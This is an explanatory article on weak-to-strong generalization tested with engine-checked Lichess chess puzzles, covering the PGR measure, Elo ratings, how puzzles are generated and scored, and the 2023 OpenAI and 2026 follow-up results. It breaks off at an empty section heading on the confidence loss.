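# Chess puzzles with engine-checked answers as a test of weak-to-strong generalization

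## Weak supervisors, strong students and why chess is used to study them

In machine learning, weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a strong model learns a task only from a weaker supervisor's answers, many of them wrong, and still ends up better at the task than the supervisor. Researchers care about it because people may have to train AI systems whose answers they cannot check. Much of the training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant relies on human judgement. People compare a model's answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback trains the model to give more of the kind they prefer. This works as long as people can tell which answer is better. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. A human reviewer could not reliably tell whether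 that code does what the user wanted or is safe to run.

The reviewer in this example is a weak supervisor. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI had no broadly superhuman model to experiment on, so they used a small model in place of the human and a larger model in place of the superhuman one. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), asks whether small models can supervise large ones.

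It isn't obvious that a strong student can outperform the weak supervisor that trains it. Training rewards the student for matching the supervisor's answers, mistakes included, and with unlimited data, a student that matched them perfectly would be no better than its supervisor. But the student might still do better because it has already learned a great deal during pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. On this view, the supervisor's answers only have to show which task people want done, and the student can do it with abilities it already has.

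Which of these happens probably depends on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. Suppose a supervisor gets 30% of chess positions right. If its errors follow no pattern, the easiest pattern for a student to learn is the one behind the correct answers. But if the supervisor takes a pawn whenever it can, that habit is also a pattern, and the student may well learn it. In initial experiments outside chess, Burns and colleagues found that students generalized better when the supervisor's errors were harder to imitate.

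### The three training runs

The standard experiment uses a task, a set of problems with known correct answers, and two pretrained models of different sizes. It has three rounds of finetuning, which is further training on a specific task.

1. **The weak supervisor.** The researchers finetune the small model on correct answers. They then give it problems that it did not see in training and record what it answers. These answers, right or wrong, are the weak labels.
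2. **The strong student.** They finetune the large model on those problems, with the weak labels as the training targets. The student never sees a correct answer except where the supervisor happened to give one.
3. **The strong ceiling.** They go back to the same large pretrained model and finetune it on correct answers.

All three models then take the same test, and the researchers mark it with the correct answers.

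The weak supervisor is trained on correct answers because it stands in for a person who understands the task but is not very good at it. Its small size limits how good it becomes. It then labels new problems, because on problems from its own training set it could partly repeat the answers it had seen, and the labels would overstate its ability. For their language tasks, Burns and colleagues split each dataset in half, trained the supervisor on one half and had it label the other.

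The third run trains the strong model on correct answers, which nobody could do in the situation the experiment is meant to imitate. If people had correct answers for a superhuman model's problems, they would train on those and not need a weak supervisor. Burns and colleagues use the correct answers only for measurement. The ceiling estimates what the strong model can do when its training signal has no errors. Without it, a student's score is hard to interpret, because a student at 40% might have reached its limit or might have been capable of 80%.

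### Performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues combine the three scores into one number, the performance gap recovered, or PGR. Later papers have kept both the three steps and the measure, which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes out in essentially this form:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student score} - \text{supervisor score}}{\text{ceiling score} - \text{supervisor score}}$$

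In an invented example, the supervisor solves 30% of the test puzzles, the student 40% and the ceiling model 60%. The student closes 10 of the 30 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 10/30, or about 0.33.

A PGR of 0 means that the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that training on weak labels worked as well as training on correct ones. PGR can also fall outside this range. A student that scored 27% in this example would have a PGR of −0.1, and one that beat the ceiling model would have a PGR above 1.

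PGR is easy to misread because it is a ratio. When the supervisor's score is close to the ceiling, small measurement errors change PGR a lot. With a supervisor at 58% and a ceiling at 60%, one point on the student's score moves PGR by 0.5. PGR can also fall while the student improves. If a bigger model with a ceiling of 80% replaced the strong model above and reached 42% on the same weak labels, it would solve more puzzles than the first student, but its PGR would fall to 12/50, or 0.24. The raw scores are therefore worth checking too, especially when an experiment varies the size of the student.

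*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026), whose three test domains include chess puzzles, reports Recovery, a measure similar to PGR. Recovery uses the same formula but replaces the supervisor's score with the strong model's score before any finetuning (the zero-shot baseline). In the paper's chess setup that baseline was 0.0% for every model, so Recovery there is the student's score divided by the ceiling's. With the invented scores of 30% for the supervisor, 40% for the student and 60% for the ceiling, Recovery would be 67% and PGR would be 0.33. A student that only equalled its supervisor at 30% would still get a Recovery of 50%, so a high Recovery on chess does not by itself show that a student outperformed its supervisor.

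### Engines, depth, puzzles and move lists

A chess engine is a program that takes a position and chooses a move. The classic method is to try each legal move, then each reply, and so on down a branching tree. At the end of each line, the engine scores how good the resulting position looks, then works backwards from these scores, assuming each side picks its best move. Search depth is how many moves ahead the engine looks before scoring a position, counting both sides' moves.

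How well a chess engine plays depends heavily on how deep it searches. A simple engine that searches only to depth 1 might take a pawn with its queen because that puts it a pawn ahead. A search to depth 2 would have included the opponent's reply, which takes the queen. The number of lines to search grows quickly with depth. With about 30 legal moves in each position, there are about 900 lines two moves ahead and 810,000 four moves ahead. Strong engines search much deeper than these numbers suggest because they skip branches that cannot affect the choice of move. Stockfish, the free, open-source engine most relevant here, searches this way and evaluates positions with a neural network.

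A chess puzzle pairs a position with the best move, or short sequence of best moves, that the solver has to find. Most of the puzzles in this research come from Lichess, a free chess website that rates each puzzle's difficulty based on people's attempts to solve it.

Chess suits language models, which work on text, because players have long written games down as lists of moves. In "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6", White moves a pawn to the square e4, Black replies with a pawn to e5, White moves a knight (N) to f3 and Black moves one to c6. Anyone who knows the rules can rebuild the position from such a list, and a model that predicts the next item is in effect playing a move.

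### Elo ratings

Chess measures playing strength with Elo ratings, after the physicist Arpad Elo, who devised the system. A rating is a number fitted so that the difference between two players predicts their results. If player A has rating $R_A$ and player B has rating $R_B$, A's expected score is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Equal ratings give 0.5. An advantage of 100 points gives 0.64, 200 points gives 0.76 and 400 points about 0.91. After a game the system compares A's actual score $S_A$ with the expected one and adds $K(S_A - E_A)$ to A's rating, where $K$ sets how fast ratings move. For top players $K$ is 10, so a win over an equal opponent brings 5 points.

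The rating formula uses only the differences between players' ratings, so adding 500 points to everyone's rating would not change any prediction. A rating therefore has meaning only within the pool of players whose games produced it, which causes problems when comparing engines with people.

In November 2026 Stockfish had a rating of about 3650 on the main list of CCRL, a volunteer group that plays engines against one another, with 15 minutes for every 40 moves. The top human, Magnus Carlsen, had 2804 in December 2026, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). The 846-point gap would predict a score of over 99% for Stockfish against Carlsen if both ratings came from the same pool of players. But Carlsen's rating comes from games against people and Stockfish's from games against engines, and almost no games connect the two pools. Stefan Pohl Computer Chess (2026), a website that keeps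 its own engine list, no longer tries to compare its ratings with human ones and labels them "Celo", for computer Elo.

The same engine can have different ratings on different lists. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, rates Stockfish 18 at 4093 on a list for Fischer random chess, a variant with shuffled starting positions, and at 3829 on a list for another variant, Chess324. Stockfish is 264 points lower on the second list, and its closest rival, Reckless, is 279 points lower. Because the two drops are similar, the most likely explanation is that the scales have different zero points.

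Games between engines and people are better evidence that engines outclass people. In 2014 Hikaru Nakamura, then fifth in the world, played four games against Stockfish 5. In two of them he had help from an older engine, and in the other two he had White and Stockfish started a pawn down. Stockfish won each pair 1.5–0.5. Four games is a tiny sample, but the handicaps favoured Nakamura, and Stockfish has improved enormously since. In 2020 its developers estimated that version 11, running on an ordinary four-core processor, could match the human champion with a thousandth of the champion's thinking time. If the champion had two hours, the engine would need about seven seconds for the whole game. The developers report that Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, is up to 44 rating points stronger than version 18, enough for an expected score of about 56% against it.

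### Why chess suits the test

The main attraction is where the correct answers come from. In most tasks people supply them. Burns and colleagues also tested their method on the preference data behind ChatGPT, for instance, and there the correct answer is by definition whatever the human raters preferred. A student that judged better than the raters would lose marks for it. A chess engine can say that a move is best when no person would have found it, so in principle chess leaves room to score a student above human level. (The supervisors in the 2023 experiment were small models, so that experiment didn't use this room.)

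Chess also offers supervisors of almost any strength. Researchers can use a small language model, an engine limited to a shallow search, the games of human players at a chosen rating, or a network that imitates such players. In many other fields, a weaker supervisor is a smaller model, and its score on the task itself is the only measure of how much weaker it is. Puzzle ratings measure difficulty, so researchers can also check whether a student improved on hard puzzles or only solved more of the easy ones.

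A smaller advantage of chess puzzles is that guessing rarely works. Burns and colleagues turned their 22 language datasets into yes/no questions, on which random guessing scores 50%. In a puzzle the model has to produce the move, and a random legal move would be right only about 3% of the time. This leaves far more room between a poor supervisor's score and a good ceiling. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) recommends chess for studies of generalization because the rules are fixed, the whole position is visible and superhuman engines give reliable evaluations.

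The same paper also reports that the language models it examined played decently in positions like those they had probably met in training, but that their play was brittle elsewhere. This is a reason for caution about the optimistic argument for weak-to-strong generalization, which needs the strong model to have the ability already. A model that writes good code can plausibly also tell whether code follows instructions, but it is less clear that a model that has read a lot of text can already play chess. The 0.0% baseline that Uzunoğlu and colleagues report may be due as much to the format of the test as to a lack of skill, but their students still showed no usable puzzle-solving ability before finetuning. Chess may therefore be a harsher test than the tasks people most want to supervise, since a student may have to learn part of the game from the weak labels. Burns and colleagues did get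 more mixed results on chess than on their language tasks.

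## How a puzzle gets its answer and its difficulty rating

The puzzles in the Lichess database come from games that people played on the site. Software found them, and Stockfish supplied the answers. The version released in July 2026 holds 6,057,356 puzzles.

In one sample entry on the download page, White's queen on f7 is giving check, and Black moves the king to d7, which allows checkmate in two. White plays a bishop to e6 with check, the king can only go to d8, and the queen mates on f8. The database stores the position before Black's king move, followed by a list of these four moves. The site automatically plays the first move, which is the opponent's, and the solver has to find the second and fourth.

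To find such positions, Lichess went through 600 million games already analyzed by computer and used Stockfish to reanalyze the "interesting" positions, usually those where a player had just blundered. Engines measure an advantage in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Lichess' *Puzzle Themes* lists 2.4 million puzzles in which the solver can punish a blunder and come out at least 600 centipawns ahead. Another 2.0 million end in checkmate, and 1.9 million give the solver a smaller advantage. In a few, the solver has to save a bad position.

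Stockfish examines 40 million positions each time it re-analyses a candidate, and the whole job took more than 100 years of processor time. The 40-million limit is 16 times the one for the previous puzzle set, not counting improvements to the engine, according to Lichess' *New Puzzles are here!*, the 2020 announcement of the current system. The extra search matters because some winning moves look terrible at first. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025) includes a position in which White wins by giving up both rooks. Even Stockfish takes a moment to find the first move, but it then confirms that no other move wins.

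### The only-move rule

Lichess requires every move the solver has to find to be an "only move": any alternative would make the solver's position considerably worse. To check this, the puzzle generator compares winning chances instead of raw centipawns. Lichess converts an evaluation of $c$ centipawns into a percentage with a formula that simplifies to

$$\text{Win\%} = \frac{100}{1 + e^{-0.00368208\,c}}$$

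The curve comes from real games between players rated about 2300. It is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. A drop from 0 to −300 centipawns lowers a player's winning chances by 25 percentage points, but a drop from +1000 to +700 lowers them by fewer than 5. So a position where one move wins a queen and another wins a rook could well fail the test, because both moves should win the game.

Lichess used to handle such positions differently. *how training puzzles are generated* describes an earlier generator that accepted alternative solutions within 10% of the best move's evaluation if they also won material quickly enough. Solvers who chose a move within 20% got another try. The current rule discards ambiguous positions, which is convenient for machine learning because one stored answer is then enough to mark a model's move.

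The exception is mate in one. If several moves give checkmate, Lichess keeps the puzzle and accepts any of them, but the downloadable file lists only one. In longer puzzles, several moves can be correct only on the last move, so this doesn't affect researchers who score the first move. About 15% of the puzzles are one move long, and not all of those are mates.

Outside these cases the answers look very reliable. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested several engines on 10,000 Lichess puzzles and required the complete solution. Stockfish 16, given 50 milliseconds per legal move, solved 99.8%. Its score could be partly due to an earlier version of Stockfish having generated the answers, but Leela Chess Zero, a separately developed engine, solved 99.6%.

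### How people's attempts set the rating

Lichess bases a puzzle's difficulty rating on solvers' results, without using Stockfish. It treats each attempt as a rated game between the solver and the puzzle. If the solver succeeds, the solver's rating rises and the puzzle's falls, and the reverse happens if the solver fails. The site uses Glicko-2, which works much like Elo but also keeps a rating deviation, a measure of how uncertain the rating is. A new puzzle has a large deviation, so its first few results move its rating a lot. With three million attempts a day across the site in 2020, Lichess expected new ratings to settle within days.

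The mate-in-two sample had a rating of 1760 and a deviation of 80 after 72 attempts. Two deviations on either side give a range of 1600 to 1920, which is wide for sorting individual puzzles by difficulty but matters much less for averages over thousands. Ratings keep drifting with further attempts, though more slowly. One puzzle was rated 1913 after 6,230 attempts in *lichess puzzles*, a copy of the database, and 1942 after 7,530 attempts in another copy.

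A solver whose puzzle rating is 1760 should solve a 1760 puzzle about half the time. Puzzle ratings come from a separate pool from game ratings, so the same odds may not hold for a player whose game rating is 1760.

The rating also measures difficulty for people, and different things may be hard for a language model. A person sees the board, but a model given only a list of moves has to work out where every piece stands, so a simple capture 60 moves into a game might be harder for it than a subtle tactic after 15. Rating is still a sensible way to separate easy puzzles from hard ones, but a model's score on 2000-rated puzzles isn't evidence that it plays like a person who can solve them.

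Researchers also score models differently from the way Lichess scores solvers. On Lichess, a solver has to complete the whole solution, which takes at least two moves in about 85% of puzzles. Burns and colleagues score only the first move. *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025), a set of chess tests for language models, does the same and also leaves out puzzles with long solutions. If a model found each move in a three-move puzzle with a probability of 80%, independently of the others, it would get the first move right 80% of the time but the whole solution only 51% of the time. A puzzle may also be rated highly because its third move is difficult, so a model scored only on the first move can get credit for a highly rated puzzle by finding an easy move. Accuracy figures from papers with different scoring rules are therefore not comparable, even when the puzzles come from the same database.

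### From a puzzle to a training example

Burns and colleagues took their puzzles from a dataset introduced in *Datasets for Studying Generalization from Easy to Hard Examples* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021). The dataset sorts problems by difficulty so that researchers can train a model on easy ones and test it on harder ones, which Burns and colleagues also tried with chess. Its chess puzzles came from Lichess and already had difficulty ratings. At the time, Lichess had used Stockfish 12 and 13 to search 200 million games for puzzles.

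Schwarzschild and colleagues represented each position as twelve 8×8 grids, one for each kind of piece on each side, with a 1 wherever there is such a piece. The answer is another 8×8 grid that marks the squares a piece moves from and to. For convenience, they left out castling rights and *en passant*, a special pawn capture, both of which depend on earlier moves.

The pretraining data for the language models in the OpenAI experiment included chess games as lists of moves, so Burns and colleagues wrote each puzzle as a list of every move in the original game up to the puzzle position. The model has to supply the next move without a board diagram or the puzzle's difficulty rating.

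The paper gives two examples. The easy one, rated 695, lists the game's moves through White's 22nd, a rook move to c1, leaving Black to reply. The answer is "Qxc1+", meaning the queen takes the rook with check. White's bishop can recapture, but it then no longer blocks Black's rook, which goes to e1 and gives checkmate. The hard one, rated 2253, stops after 41 moves by each side, and the answer is "Qf5". The notation shows that this move neither captures nor gives check, and people often overlook such moves.

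The researchers score each test puzzle by exact match, counting the model's most likely continuation as correct only if it is the stored move. The model's accuracy is the share of puzzles it gets right.

In the easy example, one correct move may reveal little about how a model chose it. A model that had found the checkmate would take the rook, but so would a model that takes rooks whenever it can, and both would get full marks when graded against the stored answer.

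A program that compares moves as literal text can also reject a correct answer because of notation. "Qxc1" and "Qxc1+" describe the same move here, but the program would reject the version without the plus sign. Wen and colleagues avoid this by asking for the starting and destination squares, such as "c6c1", plus the new piece if a pawn promotes, so that each move can be written in only one way.

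### What exact match misses

Exact-match scoring counts a second winning move as wrong. The only-move rule is supposed to keep puzzles with a second winning move out of the database, but it allows alternative mates in one, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues found other evidence that some moves marked wrong are good.

It also treats all wrong moves alike. Suppose the best move in a puzzle leads to an advantage of 600 centipawns, or a 90% chance of winning. One model misses it and ends up in an equal position, with a 50% chance. Another loses its queen and is left with 4%, but both get zero. A student that finds the stored move only as often as its supervisor therefore has a PGR of 0, even if its mistakes are much less serious.

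An engine can grade the moves instead. Lichess does this in its game analysis, where it calculates the accuracy of a move from the drop in winning chances:

$$\text{Accuracy\%} = 103.1668\,e^{-0.04354\,d} - 3.1669$$

Here $d$ is the number of percentage points lost. The table applies the formula to three imperfect moves.

| Evaluation before and after the move, in centipawns | Winning chances lost, in points | Lichess accuracy | Exact match |
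|---|---|---|---|
| +190 to +176 | 1.2 | 95% | 0 |
| +1000 to +700 | 4.6 | 81% | 0 |
| 0 to −300 | 25.1 | 31% | 0 |

Grading a 5,000-puzzle test this way would take about eight minutes, with 50 milliseconds to evaluate the model's move and another 50 for the stored move in each puzzle. But the grades depend on the formula chosen, and Lichess warns that it may change its own. The grades can also hide real differences. Ruoss and colleagues count every forced mate as a 100% chance of winning, so a mate in two scores the same as a mate in ten.

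Exact match is a reasonable shortcut for puzzles because the database is built so that one move stands out. It works much worse on ordinary positions, where several moves are often about equally good. Lichess also publishes Stockfish evaluations of 395 million positions. In the sample position on its download page, one search scores the three best moves at 190, 186 and 176 centipawns, which puts their winning chances within about one percentage point of each other. That search ranks a pawn move first and a bishop move second, but a deeper search ranks the bishop move first, at 311 centipawns. Under exact match, a model that chose the bishop move would be marked wrong using the first search and right using the second.

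Ruoss and colleagues worked mostly with positions from whole games, where several moves can tie for best. They had Stockfish estimate the winning chances after every legal move and used the best move as the answer, choosing arbitrarily when there was a tie. They measured how often a model chose that exact move, and also how closely its ranking of all the legal moves agreed with Stockfish's, on a scale from −1 for the reverse order to 1 for the same order. A model that swaps two nearly equal moves loses very little on the ranking measure.

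Puzzle accuracy is also an imperfect guide to how well a model plays whole games. Someone solving a puzzle knows there is something to find, while a player has to notice it, and most moves in a game involve no tactic at all. In the experiments by Ruoss and colleagues, their smallest model solved 88.9% of the puzzles, and Leela Chess Zero's move-choosing network, without any search, solved 88.6%. But in a tournament among the systems, the Leela network's rating was 267 points higher, which corresponds to an expected score of about 82% against the smaller model. The two also differ in other ways, such as Leela's network receiving the earlier moves of the game, but models with nearly the same puzzle score can still differ widely in playing strength.

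## OpenAI's 2023 experiment: transfer fails when the supervisor is much weaker

Burns and colleagues ran the chess experiment on base models from the GPT-4 family, meaning models that had been pretrained but not yet trained to act as chat assistants. The models shared GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data and differed mainly in size. Across the whole study, the largest model used about ten million times as much pretraining computation as the smallest, so the researchers could pair a student with a supervisor almost as large as itself or with a far smaller one.

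The chess games in the pretraining data came only from players rated 1800 or higher, a good club standard, and include their blunders. A base model that continues one of these games is predicting what a decent player would do, but the correct answer to a puzzle is the best move. These are often the same, because good club players find many tactics.

The researchers finetuned each supervisor on 50,000 puzzles with correct answers. The supervisor then labelled another 50,000 puzzles for the students. The researchers tested all models on the same 5,000 puzzles. Each finetuning run went through its puzzles five times in batches of 32, or about 7,800 weight updates, with no early stopping.

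The weak label for each puzzle was the supervisor's most likely move and didn't show how close the second choice was. If a supervisor gave the correct move a probability of 20% and a losing move 21%, the student's training label was just the losing move.

### What the students scored

Burns and colleagues give the chess accuracies only as curves on a chart, but they describe the main trends. The student beat its supervisor in nearly every pairing. With the smallest supervisors, though, PGR was close to zero and the accuracy curves looked flat, with larger students scoring about the same. PGR was much higher with larger supervisors and could exceed 0.4 when the student was only a little larger than its supervisor. For a given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew. On the language tasks, by contrast, PGR rose with student size, often to above 0.5 for the largest students. EleutherAI, an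 open-source AI research group, later found consistent weak-to-strong generalization on 21 language datasets with open models.

Some of this contrast may come from differences in training. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues trained students on the supervisor's probabilities instead of a single hard answer, and went through the data twice instead of five times. They also used held-out weak labels to decide when to stop training.

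PGR can also be near zero when the student is clearly better than its supervisor. For example, if the supervisor solved 5% of puzzles, the student 10% and the ceiling 85%, the student would solve twice as many puzzles as its supervisor but have a PGR of only 0.06.

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports a similar pattern outside chess, in training models to follow human preferences. A student with 7 billion parameters improved more under a supervisor of the same size than under one with 1.5 billion. Neither this comparison nor the chess one establishes that a large gap between the two models does the harm, because a larger supervisor is closer to the student in size and also gives more correct answers. The better answers could account for all of the improvement.

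Keeping the supervisor fixed and enlarging the student avoids this problem, because every student then trains on the same labels. PGR fell on chess in this comparison. But a larger student also has a higher ceiling, which is part of the PGR formula.

In the earlier invented example, the supervisor scored 30%, the student scored 40% and the ceiling was 60%, so PGR was 0.33. If a larger student with a ceiling of 80% also scores 40%, PGR drops to 10/50, or 0.20, although both students solve the same number of puzzles. With the same supervisor, PGR falls whenever the student's score rises by less than the old PGR times the rise in the ceiling. Here that is 0.33 × 20, or about 6.7 points, so the larger student would need to score about 47% to keep PGR at 0.33.

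The fall in PGR does not show that larger students played worse, but it is still a problem. In the example, the smaller student ends up 20 points short of what it could do with correct labels, and the larger one 40 points short. That shortfall is what matters if the aim is to use the full ability of a very strong model.

It is unclear whether larger models did worse. In the 2023 paper, Burns and colleagues wrote that the accuracy curves looked concave and might show this pattern, called inverse scaling. They left the remark out of the version they published at a conference in 2024, so it seems safer to treat the curves as flattening out. The flattening was enough of a problem that the researchers tried bootstrapping through models of intermediate size.

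### Students that did worse than before training

Besides measuring PGR, which compares a student with its supervisor, Burns and colleagues compared each student with the same model before any finetuning on puzzles. This zero-shot baseline was demanding because the base models had seen many games written as move lists, and larger models scored higher on it. Some students with much weaker supervisors solved fewer puzzles after training on the weak labels than before.

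PGR can be positive despite this kind of loss. In the example with the 80% ceiling, suppose the larger model had a zero-shot score of 45% and scores 40% after training. It still beats its 30% supervisor and has a PGR of 0.20, but it would have scored 5 points higher without training on the supervisor's labels. Replacing the supervisor's score with the zero-shot score in the formula gives −5/35, or about −0.14.

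The base models already showed some of their chess knowledge without any labels, and in some cases training on weak labels made them show less of it. This counts against the main argument that weak-to-strong generalization should work. Burns and colleagues made that argument in OpenAI's announcement, writing that with strong pretrained models "we just need to elicit their latent knowledge".

I would not be right to read this as a refutation, since it happened only in some cases and only with much weaker supervisors.

 

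A positive PGR on chess means that the student beat its supervisor, but it may have done so because it kept some of the skill it learned from human games, which were a better source of moves than a tiny model. Those games also limit the analogy with superhuman AI. The student must beat its own zero-shot score as well as its supervisor's score before the result is evidence that weak labels drew out hidden knowledge. The later chess experiments by Uzunoğlu and colleagues cannot settle whether weak labels do this, because their base models often failed to produce a valid move.

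The ceiling, which Burns and colleagues describe as roughly all of the strong model's knowledge, may also include new chess skill learned from the 50,000 correct answers used to train a ceiling model. Elicitation could not close the part of the gap between student and ceiling that comes from this new skill. Training ceiling models on fewer correct answers would help test for this. If a few hundred answers bring a model close to the score it reaches with all 50,000, it probably had the skill already.

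*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) attributes weak-to-strong gains to complementary knowledge as well as elicitation. If the supervisor has knowledge the student lacks, a student with 60% accuracy could reach 75% by training on labels from a supervisor with 70% accuracy. This fits the chess results fairly well, because a tiny model that has seen the same games as GPT-4 and learned less from them probably has little knowledge that GPT-4 lacks.

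### A shortage of correct labels

The simplest explanation for the poor transfer is that a very weak supervisor gives few correct labels. Random guessing gets half the labels right on the yes/no language tasks, but a chess supervisor that solves 5% of puzzles would get only 2,500 of 50,000 labels right.

Labels that are correct only 5% of the time can still help identify the correct move, because the errors can be spread over many wrong moves. Suppose there are 30 legal moves and the supervisor's errors fall evenly on the 29 wrong ones. Each wrong move then gets about 3.3% of the labels, so the correct move is about 1.5 times as common as any other. A yes/no supervisor with 60% accuracy gives about the same ratio, 60 to 40. With enough similar positions, a student could in principle learn the correct answer in either case.

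But real supervisors don't spread their errors evenly over the wrong moves. If a small model makes the same tempting but wrong capture in 40% of positions of some type and finds the best move in 5%, more labels from it would only reinforce the capture. So the number of possible moves matters less than whether the errors are concentrated on a few of them.

The 2026 experiments also suggest that students can learn from training sets with few correct labels. One of the supervisors that Uzunoğlu and colleagues used solved only 6.9% of the test puzzles, so probably about 3,450 of the 50,000 training labels were correct. A student with 4 billion parameters reached 27.0% with naive finetuning on this set, but the same model scored only 4.0% when it trained on 5,000 labels that were all correct. The larger set gave it ten times as many updates, and even wrong moves can teach a model how to write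 a legal answer, so the comparison is weak evidence about chess skill. It does show that the number of correct labels is a poor predictor of the student's score.

Under that 6.9% supervisor, naive students also kept improving with size, from 22.1% at 1.7 billion parameters to 38.1% at 14 billion. This looks very different from OpenAI's flat curves, but both results can be right because the largest student had only about 23 times as many parameters as its supervisor, while the gaps in the OpenAI experiment were several orders of magnitude of computation.

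A shortage of correct labels does less to explain why some students fell below their zero-shot scores. If missing information were the only problem, those students should have stayed close to where they started, so the wrong labels probably harmed them. Consistent with this, Burns and colleagues found that keeping only the labels with the highest supervisor confidence helped when the labels were very bad, but not when they were better.

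### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

Wrong labels can teach the student to repeat the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues measured this using agreement, the share of test problems on which student and supervisor give the same answer.

On all of OpenAI's tasks, including chess, agreement between student and supervisor was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which is a sign of shared mistakes. If a supervisor solves 30% of the puzzles and its student agrees with it on 45%, both can be right on at most 30%, so they must have chosen the same wrong move on at least 15%.

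Some of these shared mistakes may not come from the weak labels. Both models learned from the same pretraining data, so a natural-looking blunder might be the most likely move for each anyway. A fair baseline would be how often the large model agreed with the supervisor before finetuning.

Tests on other tasks give good evidence that copying the supervisor can ruin the transfer. Burns and colleagues added the supervisor's answer to the end of every question in a set of language tasks, so that the student only had to repeat it, and average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. On the preference data behind ChatGPT, students with much weaker supervisors often improved at first, then got worse well before finishing one pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on the preference data and about 15 on the language tasks, but finding that moment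 requires the correct answers.

The chess students trained on their weak labels five times, which gave them plenty of opportunity to learn the labels' errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes from theory and experiments that a strong model should not train too much on weak labels for this reason. Adding more labels can have the same effect as making more passes. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites large studies of distillation, in which one model trains on another's outputs. In those studies, adding more supervisor-labelled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage, even when the student was much more capable.

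But on chess, larger students agreed with the supervisor less, which counts against copying as the whole explanation. A larger model has more capacity to fit the supervisor's answers, so if students were becoming better copies, agreement should have risen. Copying may well hold back students of every size, but it doesn't explain why the larger ones, which copied less, gained so little.

The larger students may instead have replaced some of their supervisor's errors with errors of their own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small and a large student both solve 40% of the puzzles. If the small student repeats the supervisor's wrong move on 33% of the puzzles and the large one on 21%, then the small student makes a different mistake on 27% and the large one on 39%. The published chess curve can't confirm this explanation because it doesn't separate agreement on correct moves from agreement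 on mistakes. On the language tasks, however, the decline in agreement with the supervisor was especially strong where the supervisor was wrong.

A student's disagreement with its supervisor is often a good sign. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, relate the student's expected advantage to how far its predictions differ from the supervisor's. They find that a student is more likely to outperform its supervisor if it approximates, roughly, the average of the supervisors that repeated training would produce. Averaging removes errors peculiar to one training run, but it would not remove a mistake that every small model makes, such as missing a quiet move. Most errors on hard puzzles may be of this second kind.

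### Damage to what pretraining taught

Finetuning changes the weights that store what a model learned in pretraining. With a very weak supervisor, most of the about 7,800 updates push the student towards bad moves. These updates could make it worse at chess in general, without making it play like its supervisor.

The zero-shot comparison is the best evidence for such damage because it shows a decline, not just a failure to improve. Damage would also explain why agreement falls while accuracy stays flat, since a student that had lost skill would make new mistakes of its own.

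If damage were the main problem, limiting how much the weights change should help. Burns and colleagues tried training only a small set of added parameters (LoRA), penalizing large weights more strongly, and training a simple output layer before adjusting the rest of the model. None of these brought a significant improvement, but the trials were preliminary and not carefully tuned, so they are only weak evidence against this explanation.

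A lower score also doesn't prove that the model has lost the knowledge. On a subset of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Probes trained on correct answers averaged 72% on the base models. After the models were trained on weak labels, the same kind of probe averaged 78%, not far below the 82% from finetuning on correct answers. So training on flawed labels made the correct answers easier to read from the activations, even though the models' own answers were worse. A student model in chess might likewise represent the position well internally and still output a bad move.

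### Control runs that would separate the explanations

Burns and colleagues ran a control on a set of science questions, comparing two kinds of weak labels with the same accuracy. The student barely improved on the labels when they came from a simpler classifier that it could imitate perfectly, but it was much more accurate than its labels when the errors were made by flipping correct labels at random.

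The chess version would replace each of the supervisor's wrong moves with a random legal one, leaving the share of correct labels unchanged. Two further runs would help test the remaining explanations. The table shows, for each explanation, the result to expect if it were the main one.

| Control run | Shortage of correct labels | Copying | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the supervisor's errors with random legal moves | Student still does poorly | Student does much better | Student still does poorly |
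| Remove the wrong labels and keep the correct ones | Student still does poorly | Student does better | Student does better |
| After training on weak labels, add a few hundred correct answers | Student catches up with a base model given the same answers | Student catches up | Student stays behind |

Removing the wrong labels leaves mostly easy puzzles, because those are the ones a weak supervisor solves. Uzunoğlu and colleagues dealt with a similar problem when they studied filtering weak labels. In one control, they matched the difficulty of the selected puzzles while keeping the share of correct labels about the same. In another, they kept the selected puzzles but replaced the supervisor's moves with the stored answers.

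Training a large model on its own zero-shot answers would also be useful. If its score stayed the same, the harm would come from the supervisor's labels rather than the finetuning procedure.

Testing the student every few hundred updates could help show why transfer fails. If the main problem is that the student copies its supervisor's mistakes, its accuracy should rise at first and then fall as it repeats more of them. If the main problem is that training damages the student's existing ability, its accuracy should drop below the zero-shot score early on, without a matching rise in shared mistakes.

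## Filtering weak labels: results with open models in 2026

If wrong labels cause some of the harm, an obvious remedy is to remove them before the student trains. However, it is hard to tell which labels are wrong without knowing the right answers.

In 2023, Burns and colleagues tested a simple filter that kept only the 5% to 20% of labels the supervisor was most confident about. The supervisors' confidence was usually well calibrated, meaning roughly 80% of the answers they gave with 80% confidence were right. Even so, the filter helped only when label accuracy was very low, around 60%, and stopped helping at around 70% to 80%. The researchers saw this on both chess and language tasks, but they give no separate figures for chess.

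A filter like this also shrinks the training set. Keeping 5% to 20% of 50,000 chess labels would leave 2,500 to 10,000 puzzles, most of them probably easy. Once the labels are fairly good, losing that many puzzles may well outweigh the benefit of removing the bad labels.

### The confidence loss

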